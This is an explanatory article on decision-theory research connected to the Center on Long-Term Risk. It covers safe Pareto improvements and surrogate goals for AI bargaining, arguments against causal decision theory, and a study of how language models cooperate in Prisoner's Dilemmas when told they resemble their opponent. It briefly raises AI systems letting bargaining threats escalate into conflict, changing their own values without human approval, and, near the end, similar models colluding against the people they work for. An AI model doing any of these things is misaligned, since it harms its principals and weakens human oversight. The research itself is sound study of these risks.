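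In experiments on randomly generated games, the new methods produced SPIs substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. Payments between the players were particularly helpful. But random games may be quite unlike real disputes, and the new methods require more of the players. Two states on the edge of war would have to commit to paying each other or a third party, and trust everyone to honour the arrangement.

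### CLR's research agenda

DiGiovanni's agenda, which CLR published in 2026, concerns what could stop advanced AI systems from using SPIs. He expects them to use SPIs by default, but thinks they or the people supervising them might rule out the option by mistake.

One danger is that AI systems commit to demands too hastily. Suppose two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might commit before discovering that the other has too. Neither may want to promise to withdraw its demand if they clash, because that would encourage the other to demand more.

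Sensible safety rules could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. A developer might forbid the system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no human would be left to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone.

His plan has three parts. CLR will test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, fail to suggest SPIs when they would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. It will study when agents have an incentive to accept SPIs, and write a case for why AI companies should keep SPIs possible. It will also prepare to use AI systems as research assistants, although DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. His follow-up guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni,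 2026), describes how he would carry out the tests.

One of the questions he hopes to delegate is how an AI system's views on decision theory would affect its willingness to use SPIs. He worries that AI systems might not correct mistaken views on their own, so the attitudes of early systems could shape those of later ones.

A LessWrong reader asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work this out for themselves, and thought too few people worked on the theory of alignment to spare any for such a narrow subject. DiGiovanni answered that a small increase in the chance of using SPIs could be very valuable if it prevented a catastrophic conflict. He acknowledged that this argument would mainly persuade people who already shared CLR's priorities.

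### Whether an agent that never gives in needs one

Another reader thought that smart agents wouldn't need SPIs to avoid disputes over what counts as fair, because they would follow a decision theory like FDT and a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable without always preventing a deal.

As an example of such a policy, suppose two agents have to divide $10, and the responder considers $5 each to be fair. If the other agent demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Demanding $6 is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so anyone who knows the policy does better to ask for $5. Anyone who demands $6 anyway still usually gets a deal.

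DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that it is irrational to threaten someone who is *known* to have the policy. The other agent may have committed to its threat earlier, when it expected a different policy, and it will then carry out a threat that it would never have made if it had known the actual one. He also doubted whether FDT, as usually defined, implies that an agent never gives in. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case supports him, since Fiona pays if the blackmailer makes mistakes often enough.

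DiGiovanni seems right about this. A policy of refusing deters only those who predict it correctly, and a surrogate goal is useful when someone predicts wrongly. If Alice knew that Bob's agent always refused, she would have no reason to threaten it. But if she wrongly expected it to give in, she might threaten it anyway and cost Bob $1,000. If she also believed that the agent cared about burning money, she might threaten to burn money instead, and her mistake could cost Bob nothing.

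Two agents who refuse unfair demands may disagree about what is fair. Suppose one honestly believes she deserves $7 of the $10, while the other thinks they should get $5 each. He will accept her demand slightly less than 5/7 of the time, so they will lose the whole $10 in about 29% of cases, and each will blame the other for trying to extort money. FDT doesn't determine which of them is right, but with an SPI they could agree on a less wasteful outcome for when they fail to agree on a split, without first settling who is right.

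## Journal and conference papers by researchers linked to the Center on Long-Term Risk

Oesterheld and others who had worked on CLR's questions also published decision theory papers for philosophers and computer scientists. They asked what someone who doesn't know which theory is correct should do, how following CDT can leave someone worse off, and how far CDT itself can justify taking one box. A reader can follow all of these papers without accepting FDT.

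Oesterheld did his early work on surrogate goals and ECL for CLR. By 2019 he was at Duke University, and he later completed a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, his co-author on SPIs. In a podcast interview, Filan (2023) introduced him as assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, he now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, where he studies how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.

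Oesterheld kept working with many of the same people. ML Anthology's page *Oesterheld, Caspar* lists four conference papers by him from 2024 and 2025, all written with Conitzer. Johannes Treutlein, who modelled ECL as a bargaining problem, co-wrote one of the papers below and commented on another, as did Jesse Clifton, who later worked on the surrogate-goal experiments.

### Betting on evidential decision theory

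Most specialists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but few would claim to be certain that CDT is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. The universe probably contains many people who think as she does, and if EDT is correct, their choices greatly raise the stakes of hers. MacAskill came up with the argument, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and Carl Shulman had each thought of it independently and joined as co-authors. They released a working paper in 2019, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published the final version in 2021, a year after it published Levinstein and Soares.

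In their main example, the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. One box certainly contains one dose. The other contains ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable. The two theories then disagree about what is at stake:

- According to EDT, taking one box saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1. One-boxing is better by 8.8 lives.
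- According to CDT, taking both boxes always saves one more life.

Now suppose she gives EDT a 1% chance of being correct and CDT a 99% chance, and weights the stakes accordingly. One-boxing gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both boxes.

But other people may face the same kind of choice elsewhere or in the future. If her taking one box makes each of them just 1% more likely to do so, EDT's stakes rise by 0.088 lives per person. CDT's stakes remain one life, because she doesn't cause anyone else's choice. With 1,025 such people, EDT's stakes reach 99 lives. Weighted at 1%, that is 0.99, which equals CDT's weighted stakes. With more people than that, she should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues think 1,025 is a low threshold, given Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

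The argument assumes that an agent unsure whether EDT or CDT is right should hedge, giving weight to a theory she thinks is probably false if enough depends on it. Suppose the visible box contains only a stick of gum, and the opaque box may contain a million doses of a cure. Taking only the opaque box seems sensible, since all she gives up by CDT's standards is the gum. Now suppose the visible box also contains a million doses, and the predictor puts the gum in the opaque box whenever the doses go in. Taking both boxes seems sensible, since all she gives up by EDT's standards is the gum. EDT recommends one box in both cases and CDT recommends two, so neither theory alone explains why the sensible choice seems to change. In a survey that several of the paper's authors helped run, people were likewise more willing to take one box when EDT's stakes were higher.

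Another argument for hedging uses the example of a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. It seems reckless not to buy the book when lives are at stake. But a follower of either theory already knows what her theory recommends, so by that theory's standards the book is a waste of $5. Buying it makes sense only if she takes into account her uncertainty about which theory is correct.

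The agent also needs a common scale for comparing the stakes under EDT and CDT. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the two theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are, so a life saved should count equally under both. On this scale, the stakes aren't always larger under EDT. Suppose the boxes contain money for charity, and the agent has an evil twin who makes the same choice but gives half as much to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin halves the stakes under EDT but doesn't change them under CDT.

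A critic can reject hedging in favour of My Favourite Theory, the view that a person should follow whichever theory she thinks most likely to be correct. If she isn't sure whether to hedge or to follow her favourite theory, she needs a further theory to decide between them, and she can be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that someone will solve it. They therefore conclude only that, if people should hedge, altruists should usually follow EDT.

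A critic could also use these numbers to question hedging. If ten billion people faced the same choice, with the same 1% correlation, about 880 million lives would be at stake according to EDT. A credence in EDT just above one in a billion would then be enough for the agent to take one box. In an infinite universe, any credence above zero could be enough. Many people would find it hard to accept that such a small credence should outweigh everything else they believe about rational choice.

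Some people may tend to choose the opposite of what she does, and if they balanced out the people who choose as she does, the stakes under EDT would vanish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she has no reason to think she is so unusual, and that an exact balance would be a strange coincidence. If her opposites outnumbered the people who choose as she does, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT.

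DiGiovanni's objection to ECL, that agents may correlate mainly with those who share their values, doesn't undermine the wager. The wager works even if the only correlated agents are other altruists choosing between boxes of medicine, so it doesn't require anyone to help people with different values.

An infinite universe causes a different problem, because infinitely many people get the cure whatever she does. One solution is to draw larger and larger regions around her and prefer the action that does better in every region beyond some size. This rule supports the wager, but it sometimes ranks one world above another merely because the people who benefit are closer to her, even though everyone is equally well off in both.

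MacAskill and colleagues extend their argument to FDT, saying that it applies equally to someone unsure between CDT and FDT. They cite Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein for accounts of the theory. MacAskill had rejected FDT, but someone who gives it even a small chance of being correct can still make the bet. The extension is less secure than the original argument because FDT has no settled account of when a stranger's choice depends on the same function as one's own.

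### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) criticises CDT more directly. Two-boxers usually answer the complaint that they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem by saying that they make the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a case in which a follower of CDT could decline to take part without losing anything, but pays to take part.

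In their case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, 25 cents less than he paid. Followers of EDT and FDT buy neither box.

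A follower of CDT buys a box. He can't change what is in the boxes, so he values each one by how likely he thinks it is to be full before he considers his own choice. The seller has filled at least one box, because she can't have expected him to buy both. His probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. That box costs $1 and is worth at least $1.50 to him.

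| What he thinks the seller predicted | CDT's value for buying box 1 | CDT's value for buying box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% box 1, 10% box 2 | −$0.70 | +$1.70 |
| 50% box 1, 50% box 2 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Certainly neither | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |

As soon as the buyer pays, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. He could have predicted this regret, but causal decision theory still recommends buying.

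Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this into a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that someone accepts even though together they guarantee him a loss. The buyer knows on Monday that he will get the offer on Tuesday and that the seller has already made her prediction. She offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her 20 cents. He knows he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so under CDT he should pay. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. A follower of EDT would also pay on Monday if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem lies in following CDT on Tuesday.

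A causal decision theorist might reply that nobody could predict him well enough. If he chose between the boxes with a coin the seller couldn't predict, he would gain 50 cents on average. But the seller doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and fills the boxes with $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer thinks at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, but the one he buys is worth about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more games than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose code the seller can read, she can predict its choice.

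CDT also never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing a coin. At most, it permits a toss when he thinks the two boxes are equally good. If the seller can see him toss the coin, she can empty both boxes as a penalty, and CDT then rules out tossing it.

The buyer might instead defend paying the 20 cents. Causal decision theorists already accept that someone should commit to one-boxing before a predictor examines her and take both boxes afterwards. Followers of EDT face a similar conflict when the boxes are transparent, since they would like to commit before they look. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the agent loses her influence over the prediction in the first case and sees the money in the second, but nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer disagrees with himself only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

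Another option is to modify CDT so that the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever policy he would have chosen on Monday. He would then avoid the sure loss, but he would still buy a box if he got the offer without Monday's warning. It is also unclear which earlier moment should count. If he decided whether to eat a peppermint the day before a predictor examined him for Newcomb's problem, the modified theory might recommend one-boxing only because he had made that trivial decision.

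Two-boxers would do better to drop the requirement that the buyer have exact probabilities. He could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that makes it look worst. For each box, at least one distribution makes it probably empty, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, since that adds $1,000 under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", but they acknowledge this reply. The argument is therefore stronger against the usual form of CDT than against two-boxing.

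This argument is still better than most in the dispute over FDT. Anyone who can predict what a follower of CDT will do has a reason to make them this offer, whereas nobody profits from running Newcomb's problem. The argument also doesn't depend on judging agents by what happens in situations they aren't in.

Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Levinstein and Soares's paper for FDT, one of several one-boxing theories that recommend refusing the boxes and whose proponents could cite the case as support. They also cite Soares and Fallenstein on agents whose source code others can read, and Yudkowsky's TDT paper on predicting someone by copying him atom by atom. Their argument that following CDT loses money doesn't rely on any of these citations. Oesterheld has acknowledged that Stuart Armstrong described an almost identical case online, and that MIRI's Abram Demski published some similar ideas.

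### Which copy one might be

Neal and several forum commenters had noticed that CDT recommends one-boxing if the agent might be a simulation the predictor is running. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask more generally whether an agent who is suitably unsure which copy she is can always use CDT to justify the ex ante optimal policy. They judge policies as EDT would, by treating an agent's policy as evidence about everything correlated with it.

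They begin with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Suppose he tosses a coin. On heads he decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. The agent could be the real one after heads, the real one after tails, or the simulation after tails.

Philosophers disagree about how likely she should think each position is. So-called *halfers* say that she has learned nothing about the coin, so heads and tails each keep a probability of 1/2, and the chance that she is the simulation is 1/4. *Thirders* give each position a probability of 1/3, because all three come up equally often over many repetitions. If the agent is a thirder, CDT values one-boxing over two-boxing by

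1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

She would also one-box as a halfer, but thirding has a more general advantage. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied decision makers who forget what they have already done. They proved that if only exact copies of an agent are correlated with her choice, CDT never gives a thirder who expects to follow the ex ante optimal policy a reason to depart from it.

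Correlations outside such models are often messier. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In that case Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise she gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

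*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora isn't a copy of Dorothea, but she behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore treat herself as one of seven possible people, six of whom are simulations. CDT then accepts three of her possible policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average payoff | Does CDT accept the policy? |
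|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% | 2.19 | Yes |
| 100% | 2.08 | No |

CDT accepts the best policy, at about 88%, but also the worst possible one. It accepts a policy whenever no small change would improve it, and a tiny change makes almost no difference at either the top or the bottom of a smooth curve. It accepts never cooperating because a single simulation that cooperated would be outvoted by the other two. So the result shows that CDT can justify the best policy, but someone who follows CDT might still settle on a bad one.

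This method works only if the correlation has a particular mathematical form. It must be a polynomial in the agent's probabilities of taking each action, and there must be some way to write it without negative coefficients. Theodora's formula qualifies because the minus sign disappears when it is written in terms of both *p* and 1 − *p*. Cooper and colleagues go further with a method they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, which covers any correlation that changes smoothly with the agent's policy and doesn't need imaginary simulations. The agent's probability that she is at a particular decision point *s* is

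P(*s*) = ρ(*s*) × N(*s*) / Σ ρ(*s*′) × N(*s*′)

Here N(*s*) is the average number of times decision point *s* comes up, and ρ(*s*) is a weight for how strongly the choice there responds to a small change in the agent's policy. The agent also needs a rule for translating her own act into what would happen at *s*. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT accepts the ex ante optimal policy whenever the agent reasons this way.

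They also prove that no such method can always work if the correlation can jump, as it would if a predictor rewarded only agents who were certain to one-box. In at least one decision problem, CDT rejects the only optimal policy whatever theory of self-location the agent uses, provided the theory meets two modest conditions. The first is that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and thinks that her choice affects what that copy does. The second is that she gives no probability to being in situations that never occur. The positive results also require that different parts of the world randomise independently.

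Even where the mathematics works, the beliefs it requires can be strange. If twins who reason alike have shoes of different colours, each may have to think that she might be the other, even though she can see her own shoes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as she does. A causal decision theorist who is confident she knows who she is has little reason to agree.

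Cooper and colleagues mention TDT and FDT in a footnote, along with theories by Spohn and Gary Drescher. They explain that a follower of FDT treats her decision as affecting both her act and the prediction, while an agent who might be a simulation thinks that she affects only one of them, depending on whether she is the simulation. The paper's closest link to MIRI is a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, which it cites for the idea that an agent might be a simulation. According to the post's title, in certain environments without memory, CDT allows a thirder every policy that UDT allows. But Piccione and Rubinstein published a similar theorem twelve years before Dai proposed UDT.

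The paper also builds on Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 work on *imperfect recall*, the economists' term for when players forget earlier moves or can't tell two decision points apart. There they described exactly which policies a thirder who follows CDT can accept. They also co-wrote, with others, a 2024 conference paper on how hard it is to compute equilibria in games with imperfect recall. Economists and computer scientists can find these questions worthwhile without taking a side on Newcomb's problem. Not all of Conitzer's work favours EDT. In 2015 he published a Dutch book against followers of EDT, based on a puzzle about a woman who wakes up without knowing whether she has woken before.

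### Language models that learn they are alike

In 2024 Oesterheld and others released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models' views on decision theory. They found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same tendency when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The paper, which Conitzer co-wrote, examines whether models cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when told how similar they are to the other player. Oesterheld had earlier studied cooperation between learned policies that receive a signal of how much they differ.

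The researchers gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, and sampled ten decisions at each step. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores affected the models in different ways:

| Model | Behaviour as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
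| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then less, falling to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

Kundu and colleagues also propose a mathematical account of how such players might reason. A player considering a change of action assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise not change. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defecting can expect *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3. This is less than 2 whenever *b* is above 1/2, so in that case she keeps cooperating. At *b* = 0 the account matches ordinary game theory, and at *b* = 1 it matches the reasoning of someone playing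 against her exact copy. Most of the models cooperated every time only at scores above 50%.

In their written reasoning, the models usually mentioned getting the best result for themselves and rarely the total for both players. As the scores rose, they increasingly used Hofstadter's argument that similar reasoners would reach the same answer. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal decision theorist, treating the other player's choice as separate from its own even at 100%.

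This looks like evidential reasoning, but other tests make that less certain. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the same information was described as a measure of difference. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players.

In the most revealing test, the researchers told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including the Newcomb-like dataset, a personality test, and sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses. An evidential reasoner should ignore a score based on coin tosses, because it gives no evidence of how the other player decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely did so, and when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude responded to random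 scores much as they did to meaningful ones. So at least some of the cooperation comes from the word "similar" and a high number, without real evidence about the other player.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and had the models play. Some scores came from a formula, usually how often the two models gave the same answers. For others, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity.

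| Source of the score | Average payoff, score from a formula | Average payoff, models judge for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like dataset | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Very hard exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

A payoff of 1 corresponds to no cooperation, and 2 to full cooperation. The models' answers to the exam questions differed so much that using the formula's score led to almost no cooperation. When the models judged their similarity themselves, they considered themselves alike and cooperated often. This could be risky if a model uses its impression of similarity to decide whether to trust a stranger. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents might collude against the people they work for.

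Kundu and colleagues base their discussion on EDT and Hofstadter's superrationality. They cite Yudkowsky and Soares only in a footnote, for the possibility that two agents' actions are logically linked instead of merely correlated. The clearest case is two players running the same model with the same instructions, but most of the study concerns models that are only partly alike.
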